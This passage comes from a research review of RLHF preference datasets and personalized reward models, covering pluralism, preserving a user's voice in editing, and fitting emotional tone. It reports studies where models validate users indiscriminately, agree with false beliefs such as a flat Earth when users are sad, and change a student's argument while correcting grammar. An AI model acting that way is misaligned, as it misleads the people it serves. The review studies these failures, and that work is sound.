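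| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. An answer that is very helpful but also very harmful has a wide range, so it scores low. Predicting a range was useful only with this cautious scoring. Without it, both distributional models did worse than the standard one.

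The ranges also indicated that the data mixed two standards. In the version with an average and a variance, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both.

Comparisons can't determine these ranges completely, however. In the version with an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer,

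P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every μ and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that labels for two quality thresholds, in effect marking each answer as good, normal or bad, remove this ambiguity. They had reward models and language models supply these labels, so the resulting scale depends partly on those models' judgements.

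Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the strength of people's preferences instead. Their model treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. On MultiPref, it predicted choices as accurately as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and had an AUC of 0.615 for identifying contested pairs. A version trained only on which answer won had an AUC of 0.549 and predicted choices much less accurately. Recording ties and preference strength evidently helps, though a model with an AUC of 0.615 is still a weak detector of contested pairs.

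### Three datasets with separate judgements

PRISM, Community Alignment and MultiPref all let researchers link judgements to individual annotators.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | 3,603 people from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 227 experts and crowdworkers |
| Size | 68,371 rated answers | 233,319 comparisons | 10,461 pairs |
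| Answers shown | Up to four from a pool of 21 models, then two at a time from the favourite | Four from one Llama model, most of them written to represent diverse values | Two |
| People per prompt or pair | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | Four |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked participants about their backgrounds and values. Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. They rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and received no guidelines on what a good answer looked like.

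The ranking of the 21 models depended on who did the rating. One small Llama model fell seven places when only ratings from participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa. No model satisfied a majority. When the researchers compared the most popular model among US participants with three others picked at random, people chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

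Averages hid some of these differences. The researchers simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. Picking 100 white Americans instead of a representative sample seemed to raise average satisfaction across the US population, but it left non-white people worse off.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes individuals easier to study. Movva and colleagues used the dataset to measure how much the effect of each response feature varied from person to person. The choice between paragraphs and lists varied most, with a spread of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature.

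In MultiPref, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. They also recorded how strong their preference was and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used the annotators' identities to correct for individual biases towards longer answers. Their version of DPO removed about half of the lengthening that ordinary DPO caused, without reducing quality as their judge measured it. But they also proved that a developer can learn from the votes only how annotators' biases differ. If everyone favours long answers equally, the developer has to decide whether that is a bias or whether long answers really are better, because the data can't settle it.

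### Why diverse annotators are not enough

If every sampled reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsuitable one, and the dataset can't capture a preference for a reply that draws on faith.

To see how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. They wrote answers to everyday prompts that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and asked people to choose among them. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 current models answered the same prompts in English, their answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and this range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

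Sampling more answers from the same models didn't help much. On average, a set of four included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

They then tested whether this affects training. They had GPT-4o label answers to PRISM's opening prompts as if it were someone who always favoured one type of value. Llama models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved towards that value. Llama models fine-tuned on a deliberately varied set of answers from a single model beat the versions from before fine-tuning about 70–90% of the time.

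GPT-4o also judged the results, so the exact percentages depend on how it interprets these values. But it applied the same standard throughout, and only the candidate answers changed. If a model can't learn a value from PRISM's answers even when the labels consistently favour that value, recruiting more people who hold it is unlikely to help.

A drawback of asking a model for diverse answers is that what counts as diverse then depends on the model. This may have led to the irrelevant remarks about sustainability in Community Alignment.

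### The case for a single label

Developers have good reasons to keep one label per pair, and the simplest is that some disagreement is error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. Only one person judged each pair, so it is hard to tell whether a noisy label is a mistake or reflects an unusual taste. Some errors are easier to identify. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes examples whose chosen answer is rated lower in quality than the rejected one, because the labels contradict each other.

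An assistant must also give one answer when it knows nothing about the user, so a sensible default is useful. On safety, a developer may want one policy for everyone.

A model should still depart from its default when the user asks for something else, and one-sided training may make that harder. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed that side. Training them only to recognise the two sides restored much of the lost ability and largely preserved the default.

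All the labels in the main experiments favoured the same side, which is more extreme than a 60–40 split. But DPO can turn even a 60–40 split into an almost fixed default, so the finding may also apply to smaller majorities.

Another objection to replacing the single label is that personalization could isolate people by showing them only views they already hold. Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing low-risk features such as formatting, but not politics. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people see and correct what a model has inferred about them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, participants' corrections improved predictions of their later choices. Neither approach guarantees that people will encounter opposing views, but both give users or developers some control over what is personalized.

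### How well do personalized reward models work?

Personalized reward models usually share most of what they learn. In the method that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, everyone's data helps to train a small set of reward functions, and each annotator gets a separate set of weights:

reward for person n = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + …

If R₁ happened to measure brevity and R₂ gentleness, one person might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8. The model then needs to learn only a few numbers about each person.

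A simpler method corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a shared reward into that person's ratings. When someone had given few ratings, the method moved their line closer to the average line. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Stretching or shifting each person's scale left the proportion of pairs predicted correctly at 68.3%, because it doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. This method can therefore identify a harsh grader but not someone who wants different answers. Participants' demographics were also a poor substitute for their own ratings. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained about 2% of the variation in how high people's ratings were.

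Models that try to predict different people's choices have had modest success. Movva and colleagues personalized only the preference for paragraphs or lists, using up to 16 conversations per person, and improved AUC by at most 1.1%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user, and reports that leading models struggle. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models specifically to rate personalized answers. Their scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings, though trained annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

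People with unusual opinions have the most to gain from personalization, but they seem to be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, but having fewer ratings from an annotator had no clear effect on the errors. Some of these annotators may have been careless, which would make their ratings both unusual and hard to predict. The rest may hold consistent minority views that the algorithms failed to learn. The study doesn't separate the two groups.

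## Do the datasets teach a model to keep a user's own viewpoint and voice?

Suppose a parent has written an opinion piece arguing that primary schools should abolish homework. If the parent asks what people think about homework, an assistant can describe the arguments on both sides. If the parent asks whether the piece is right, it can agree. If the parent asks for a clearer version, it can rewrite the sentences without changing the position, reasons or style.

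Describing both sides, agreeing with a user and editing the user's text faithfully are separate behaviours, though they can look alike. An assistant can praise a parent's argument and then turn it into something the parent would never have written. So HH-RLHF's mild preference for answers that match the user's beliefs doesn't necessarily teach faithful editing, and a preference for balance could discourage it.

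### One opinion piece, two edits

The parent's draft begins: "Homework is stealing our kids' evenings. My son cried over fractions every night for a year because nobody at school would explain them." The parent asks an assistant to make it clearer, and two answers come back:

- Edit A: "Homework steals our kids' evenings. For a year, my son cried over fractions every night because nobody at his school would explain them."
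- Edit B: "While homework can be stressful for some families, it may also help children build good study habits. Schools should look for a balanced approach."

Edit B reads smoothly, but the son, the anger and the accusation against the school have gone.

LAION asked OASST1's rankers to consider which reply best satisfies the user's request. That favours A, because the parent asked for clarity, not balance. Under the rules, rankers who believe in homework were not supposed to mark A down for its opinion. The two-viewpoint rule doesn't apply, since the parent didn't ask for the assistant's own view.

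Other rules are harder to apply. LAION told volunteers not to provide opinions or incomplete information unless the user specifically requests them. A request to edit an opinion piece presumably counts, but the guidelines don't make this clear. They also forbid curating information "to guide the conclusion", which most opinion writers do. A volunteer who applied this rule to the parent's argument as well as the assistant's own claims could prefer B.

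Under the guidelines, the assistant should be friendly, polite and consistent in style, but no rule covers preserving the style of a user's text. An edit that kept the parent's whole argument but changed "kids" to "children" and "cried" to "experienced considerable distress" would break no explicit rule.

UltraFeedback's criteria for instruction-following penalise an answer that ignores a restriction, but the parent stated only a goal. GPT-4 could reasonably give both edits a high score, or it could treat keeping the argument as an implied restriction and give B a lower score. B would clearly deserve the lower score if the parent had added "without changing my argument", but many users wouldn't think to add that.

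B could do better on the other aspects. Cui and colleagues wanted truthful answers to be grounded in the instructions as well as in real-world knowledge, so B might lose points for adding a case that isn't in the draft. But they also wanted honest answers to express uncertainty. B's "may" and "some" could be rated as honest, while A sounds as certain as the parent. These short descriptions don't distinguish an assistant's confidence from that of a writer it is helping.

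If B gained more for apparent honesty than it lost on the other aspects, averaging the scores would make it the chosen answer. The real labels may still favour faithful edits. The audits of the three datasets looked at topics, values, refusals and style, but none counted how often an edit changed a user's position. Without that count, the best available guide is the instructions, which leave much to the annotator's judgment.

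### Training a model towards one side

If the labels did favour one kind of viewpoint, a model might become worse at writing from another when a user asked. This happened to the models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided labels, though the size of the decline depended on the training method and the test. The researchers did not use PRISM or Community Alignment because those datasets don't label which perspective each answer expresses.

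They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, one question about attitudes to uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family.

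For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama-3.1. They increased the training pressure by training longer or, with DPO and reinforcement learning, by loosening the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

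They took three measurements on the test questions:

- Default: how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt doesn't specify a view.
- Steerability: how often it follows instructions to answer from either side. It has to succeed in both directions for a question to count.
- Recognition: how often it can identify which answer expresses a described view, again for both sides.

These are the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning:

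| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% follows from the design because the researchers trained towards both ends of every dimension. For the last column, they further trained the one-sided models only to identify which answer matched a described view.

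In the middle column, the model usually couldn't identify the other side's answer, but it probably still had the knowledge and the prompts no longer brought it out. Recognition and steering both rose above 90% on unseen questions after a small number of training updates, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the opposing views from scratch. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer from one task to the other.

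The models also followed the requested view much better in their own words than in multiple-choice questions. A language model rated how closely each written answer followed that view on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. When told to argue the side opposite to its one-sided training, Llama scored 6.28 before that training and 5.12 afterwards. In multiple-choice questions, the trained models had almost stopped choosing that side. Editing an opinion piece is more like writing freely than picking an option, so the smaller drop in the written answers is the better guide to the parent's case.

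Training can fix a model's default without greatly reducing its steerability. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting, while its steerability stayed above 80% under the weakest pressure and fell below 25% under the strongest. With reinforcement learning, looser penalties made the default more one-sided, but in free writing, some of the models trained under the tightest penalties ended up the hardest to steer. The loss of steerability in free writing was more closely related to the length of training than to the strength of the reward.

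Real preference data is rarely unanimous, so the researchers also trained reward models on mixed labels. Under the strongest pressure, a 75–25 split produced a default of 93%, compared with 92% from unanimous labels. The reward models had learned to prefer the majority's choice on nearly every question, so a clear majority could fix a model's default about as firmly as complete agreement. A 55–45 split produced a default of 70%.

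A second experiment used 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which "very liberal" Democrats and "very conservative" Republicans held opposing majority views. Before further training, Llama gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. One-sided training lowered its steerability from 46% to 31% while its recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't fully explain why a model becomes less able to express a view.

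Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers set a target mix of views and penalising a model whose answers drift from it. In two preliminary tests, their method brought the mix closer to the target while training still raised the reward. The method would control which views a model expresses when the user hasn't supplied one. The parent has already supplied a view, so an edit needs a different safeguard.

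### Knowledge without flexibility

Models that companies have released show a milder version of the same problem. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B could use information in the prompt to override their default predictions. The paper gives writing an email in a particular user's style as one example of when this matters.

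The Spectrum Suite test collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many tasks, the model sees several of one person's answers or ratings and has to predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in only seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models are trained for.

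On eight datasets of general knowledge and ability, by contrast, accuracy rose in eight of 24 comparisons and fell in two. The models had kept their knowledge and could still use examples to perform a familiar task, but they had become worse at adapting to an unexpected person or pattern.

Much of the damage was overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the tuned model gave much less probability to the answers it didn't pick. Its average loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the real answer, went from 1.50 to 4.10. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%.

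Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models very strong expectations, focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or fit particular benchmarks too closely. They didn't test these explanations. The released models had also gone through their developers' full training process, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference pairs.

The paper's method, also called Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model. It gives the model a task description followed by many example outputs in random order, and trains the model to predict each output from the earlier ones. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models matched the pretrained versions' accuracy in ten of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and did worse in two. They were generally weaker than the ordinary chat versions on standard ability tests. Training on varied people's answers can evidently preserve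 flexibility, but nobody has yet fully combined that flexibility with the strengths of a chat model.

### What AI editing does to a text

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured how people's writing changes when current assistants revise it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under each of three prompts. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second simply asked for a rewrite, and the third asked the model to improve the story while "preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

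All three models changed 13 measures of style in the same direction. Given the general request for improvement, they cut contractions by 31% on average and first-person pronouns by 9%, and used 67% more commas. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.4 changed a heartbroken writer's "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". The stories also lost words such as "because" and gained phrases such as "looking back", so reflection replaced some of the narrators' explicit reasoning.

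Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The request worked well against added emotional language and longer words, but did little to stop the models from removing first-person pronouns.

A person might want some of these changes from an editor. The study didn't compare the models with human editors, so it can't show whether the models changed more than a professional editor would have.

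*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) did include a human comparison. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The students typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%, but the models cut pronouns by 31–56% even when told to make minimal edits.

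Some edits changed the argument itself. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion but gave a reason that supports the opposite one.

The grammar test is harder to interpret because the models had also received the experts' comments on content and could have been following both sets of instructions. The comments probably don't explain the whole effect, though, since emotional language changed more without them.

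Van Nuenen concluded that the rewrites mostly preserved meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that editing altered it. These findings can both be true, because the studies used similar software but made different comparisons. Van Nuenen found that a rewrite was much closer to its original than to an unrelated story, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model's revision moved further from the draft than the student's did. A high similarity score is also weak evidence that a rewrite kept the original argument, because essays for and against self-driving cars share most of their subject matter.

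### What happens when people write with AI

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those used it heavily to generate text. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI.

This fits the worry about Edit B, but it doesn't show that AI caused the neutrality, because the researchers randomised access to the model and participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write their essay. Others may have changed their minds after reading the model's arguments. The study compared groups, so it can't show how far any one essay departed from its writer's opinion.

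Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. If people can notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still be satisfied with it, the answers they choose in preference data may not show that their voice was lost.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides stronger evidence of cause, although it studied autocomplete rather than editing. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Participants wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and also wrote an email asking for leave.

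The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity between the two countries' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. The shift was small, and Indian participants with AI moved closer to the Americans' natural style than Americans with AI moved towards the Indians'. A program that guessed each writer's country from the emails was right 82.9% of the time when participants wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Emails contain few references to national dishes or holidays, so the suggestions probably affected style as well as subject matter.

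One Indian participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second description is still recognisably about Diwali, but with a few changes it could describe many other festivals. Grammar correction doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

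None of these three studies tested whether preference data was responsible. Abdulhai and colleagues speculate that training on human feedback rewards text that most people find convincing, which could explain why the models added both emotional and analytical language. Pretraining, demonstrations or the wording of the request could also contribute. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same essays to an open model's published checkpoints from before and after preference training. If only the later checkpoint softened the arguments, the likely cause would be the preference data or the way developers trained on it.

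### When faithful editing is the wrong help

People sometimes want an assistant to challenge their views. The parent may be about to debate a head teacher, for example, and need to hear the best case for homework more than they need a polished version of the draft. LAION's guidelines instruct volunteers to ask for clarification when a request has more than one reasonable reading, which suits a vague request such as "make this better". An assistant could also return the faithful edit with the main objections listed underneath and let the parent decide what to do with them.

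False claims are harder to handle. Suppose the draft also says that no study has ever found any benefit from homework. A faithful edit would make this claim clearer and perhaps more persuasive. But LAION put factual accuracy first and told rankers to penalise missing caveats, so they should rank an edit that flags the claim above one that repeats it without comment.

The assistant can point out that the claim is wrong and suggest a more accurate sentence, while leaving the demand to abolish homework as forceful as before. But if the parent ignores the warning and publishes the piece, the assistant has helped to spread a falsehood to readers who never saw the correction. For a claim about vaccines or an election, that could be a good reason to refuse to polish the sentence.

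Facts and opinions are also hard to separate. "Homework does children no good" is partly a factual claim and partly a judgement about what is good for children. Preference pairs could help a model learn to separate the two, but only if some answers correct the user's facts while keeping the user's opinion.

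## Do the datasets teach a fitting emotional tone?

Suppose two people ask an assistant, "How do I tell my manager I won't be in today?" One has just complained that the train is cancelled again, and the other has written that their mother died this morning. Both need a short message to send. Condolences would be absurd for the commuter, but the bereaved person might find a reply without them cold.

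Getting this right, which is what affective calibration means, has four parts:

- Recognition: working out what state the person is in. The commuter's irritation is obvious, but a bereaved person may sound calm and ask only about paperwork.
- Kind: choosing between sympathy, practical help, a question, a joke and other responses.
- Strength: deciding how much. One sentence of condolence may be welcome where three paragraphs would be a burden.
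- Change: adjusting as the conversation develops. If the bereaved person next asks about the rules on leave, a second round of condolences would probably get in the way.

Affective calibration means fitting the emotional tone to the situation, which takes more than politeness. "Certainly! I'd be delighted to help with that" is polite, but it is a terrible reply to someone whose mother has died. Constant warmth isn't enough either, because it suits only some situations. Affective calibration also differs from calibrated confidence, which means being as sure of a fact as the evidence warrants. Whether an assistant is gentle or brusque, it can be right or wrong about the rules on bereavement leave.

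### Instructions about tone

| Dataset | Guidance on tone |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Show empathy when a user describes a personal difficulty, answer practical questions concisely, and always be polite and friendly |
| OASST1 | Stay polite even to rude users, be friendly unless the user asks for something else, and keep the style and tone consistent |
| UltraFeedback | None of the four scored aspects is about tone, though one principle for the models writing the answers asked for "positive" and "engaging" content |

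Anthropic's distinction between personal difficulties and practical questions is little help here, because the person whose mother has died has both. OASST1's rule about consistency could even discourage a writer from changing tone when a conversation turns sad. None of the three defines how much sympathy is too much or too little.

OASST1 has some labels related to tone. According to Kilcher and colleagues, volunteers rated messages for humour and politeness. The humour ratings record how funny a reply is, not whether a joke was appropriate, but researchers could combine them with the rankings. If rankers put funny replies lower after sad prompts than after cheerful ones, the data would contain some information about when humour is appropriate.

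### What one comparison leaves open

Three hypothetical replies to the bereaved user contain the same message to the manager and differ only in how many sentences of sympathy come first. An annotator compares two of them, A and B, and picks B.

| Reply | Sentences of sympathy, s | Reward 1: s | Reward 2: −(s − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (never shown) | 5 | 5 | −16 |

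As with the two cheerful condolence drafts, the label fits both rewards equally well. But C scores far above the other responses under reward 1 and far below them under reward 2. Without a comparison that includes C, training may overshoot, as it did with Geng and colleagues' headings.

A second problem is that people like the commuter may far outnumber bereaved people in the data. A reward model's score depends on the prompt, so it could learn to favour A for the commuter and B for the bereaved user, but only if the data include enough examples of both. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs come from people with minor annoyances, who choose A 80% of the time, and 10 come from bereaved people, who choose B 90% of the time. B wins only 27 of the 100 comparisons. A reward model that did not distinguish the two groups would score B about 1 point lower than A for everyone, since ln(27/73) is about −1. Bereaved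 users would then get the bare message.

These proportions are invented, but emotional conversations do seem to be a small minority. Value Imprint put about 6% of its HH-RLHF sample in its empathy category.

In UltraFeedback, averaging the scores further weakens the signal about tone. B could gain a point for helpfulness because of its tone but lose that advantage on instruction-following, perhaps because the user asked for a message and B began with something else.

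HH-RLHF is the most useful of the three datasets for changes of tone, because the same worker usually continued the conversation throughout. UltraFeedback's examples stop after one answer, and in OASST1 a user's mood may change only because a different person wrote the later message.

### Do the labels reward emotional validation?

Emotional validation means telling people that their feelings or views make sense. It may suit someone in mourning but not someone who has just described bullying a colleague. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in preference data as one form of what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a person's "face". Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people want to maintain. Two other forms of social sycophancy are giving vague suggestions when clear guidance is possible and accepting a user's assumptions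 without challenging them.

They had GPT-4o check for all three in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. They did the same for pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from UltraFeedback, PRISM and a dataset from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. They did not test OASST1.

| Behaviour | Advice: chosen | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: chosen | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
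| Vague suggestions | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small. In advice pairs where only one answer validated the user, that answer won about 55% of the time, assuming the two answers in each pair validated the user independently. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would raise the odds of validation about sevenfold.

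These counts can't show whether the labels teach a fitting tone. Kind words to a widow and to a bully both count as validation, so a dataset that rewarded validation only where it was deserved could produce the same 38% and 33%. HH-RLHF is also limited because only about one in 20 chosen replies validated the user at all.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, chat models validated people far more often than the responses in the preference data did. Across 11 models, 72% of replies to general requests for advice included emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies. When a 32-year-old married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident in making friends, a person suggested a parent-and-baby group. DeepSeek's model began by saying that it wanted to validate her feelings and that they were completely normal.

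The human rate isn't necessarily the right one, since strangers answering questions online may be terser than a good friend would be. But some of the models' validation was indiscriminate. The researchers took 1,591 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other side. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

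Asking the models for better judgement didn't fix this. When the researchers told models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming people even when it was appropriate. After the researchers added "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction, the models tended to validate nearly everyone or hardly anyone. GPT-4o became more validating than before.

DPO on purpose-built pairs worked better. In each pair, the researchers marked the validating answer as preferred if a human reply had validated the person, and the non-validating answer if it hadn't. For general advice, this training moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 59 points above the human rate of validation to 12 points below it. On posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the model ended up 3 points below the human rate. So preference pairs can change this behaviour substantially when they contain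 the right contrast. But the score is an average over many prompts, so a model could get a perfect score by matching the human rate overall, even if it validated different people than the human replies did.

### Demonstrations may matter more

Preference labels may not cause most of the validation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran tests from *ELEPHANT* on three open models at each stage of their training. Each score below is the average of two measures of validation, one of vagueness and one of accepting assumptions.

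| Model | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families, while the pretrained models already had a strong tendency to accept assumptions. Preference training raised the overall score only for OLMo 3, by 4 points.

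Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most were demonstration datasets. Many of these involved personas, and their text used words such as "pleased" and "glad". Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

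Chosen answers still scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, which agrees with the small preference for validation in *ELEPHANT*. The labels can favour validation slightly even though models have already learned most of it from the demonstrations. Preferences may also have influenced the demonstrations, because other companies' chat models wrote many of them after their own preference training.

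If most demonstrations open with the same warm sentence, the model will use it before preference training begins. A developer who wants a fitting tone therefore can't rely on preference training to correct it.

### The cost of being warm all the time

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when a model learns to be warm in every reply. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, one of UltraFeedback's sources of prompts, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in warmer language while keeping the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

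In the tests, the models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers. In some tests, the question also included a personal remark or a mistaken belief.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
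| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' example, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives increases in error rate of 10 to 30 points, but when nothing was added to the questions, the average increases on the four question sets ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points.

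Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

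This is stronger evidence against constant warmth than against a fitting tone. Ibrahim and colleagues balanced the conversations across factual, technical, creative and other requests, so the models learned to be warm about everything. Their idea of warmth also included validating language, so some of the extra agreement may come from learning to validate people rather than to sound kind. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, though they didn't test this.

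### Kind words and bad advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied the tone of advice separately from its content to test whether warmth also makes bad advice more persuasive. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

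Endorsement raised people's ratings of how right they were by 62% on a seven-point scale, and made them 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Whether the style was warm or neutral had no significant effect on either measure. Warm criticism worked about as well as neutral criticism, so honest advice can be warm.

Together with the experiments on warmth training, this suggests that tone and content tend to change together in training, even though a written answer can vary one without the other. Preference pairs could help separate them if both answers were equally kind and only one was honest.

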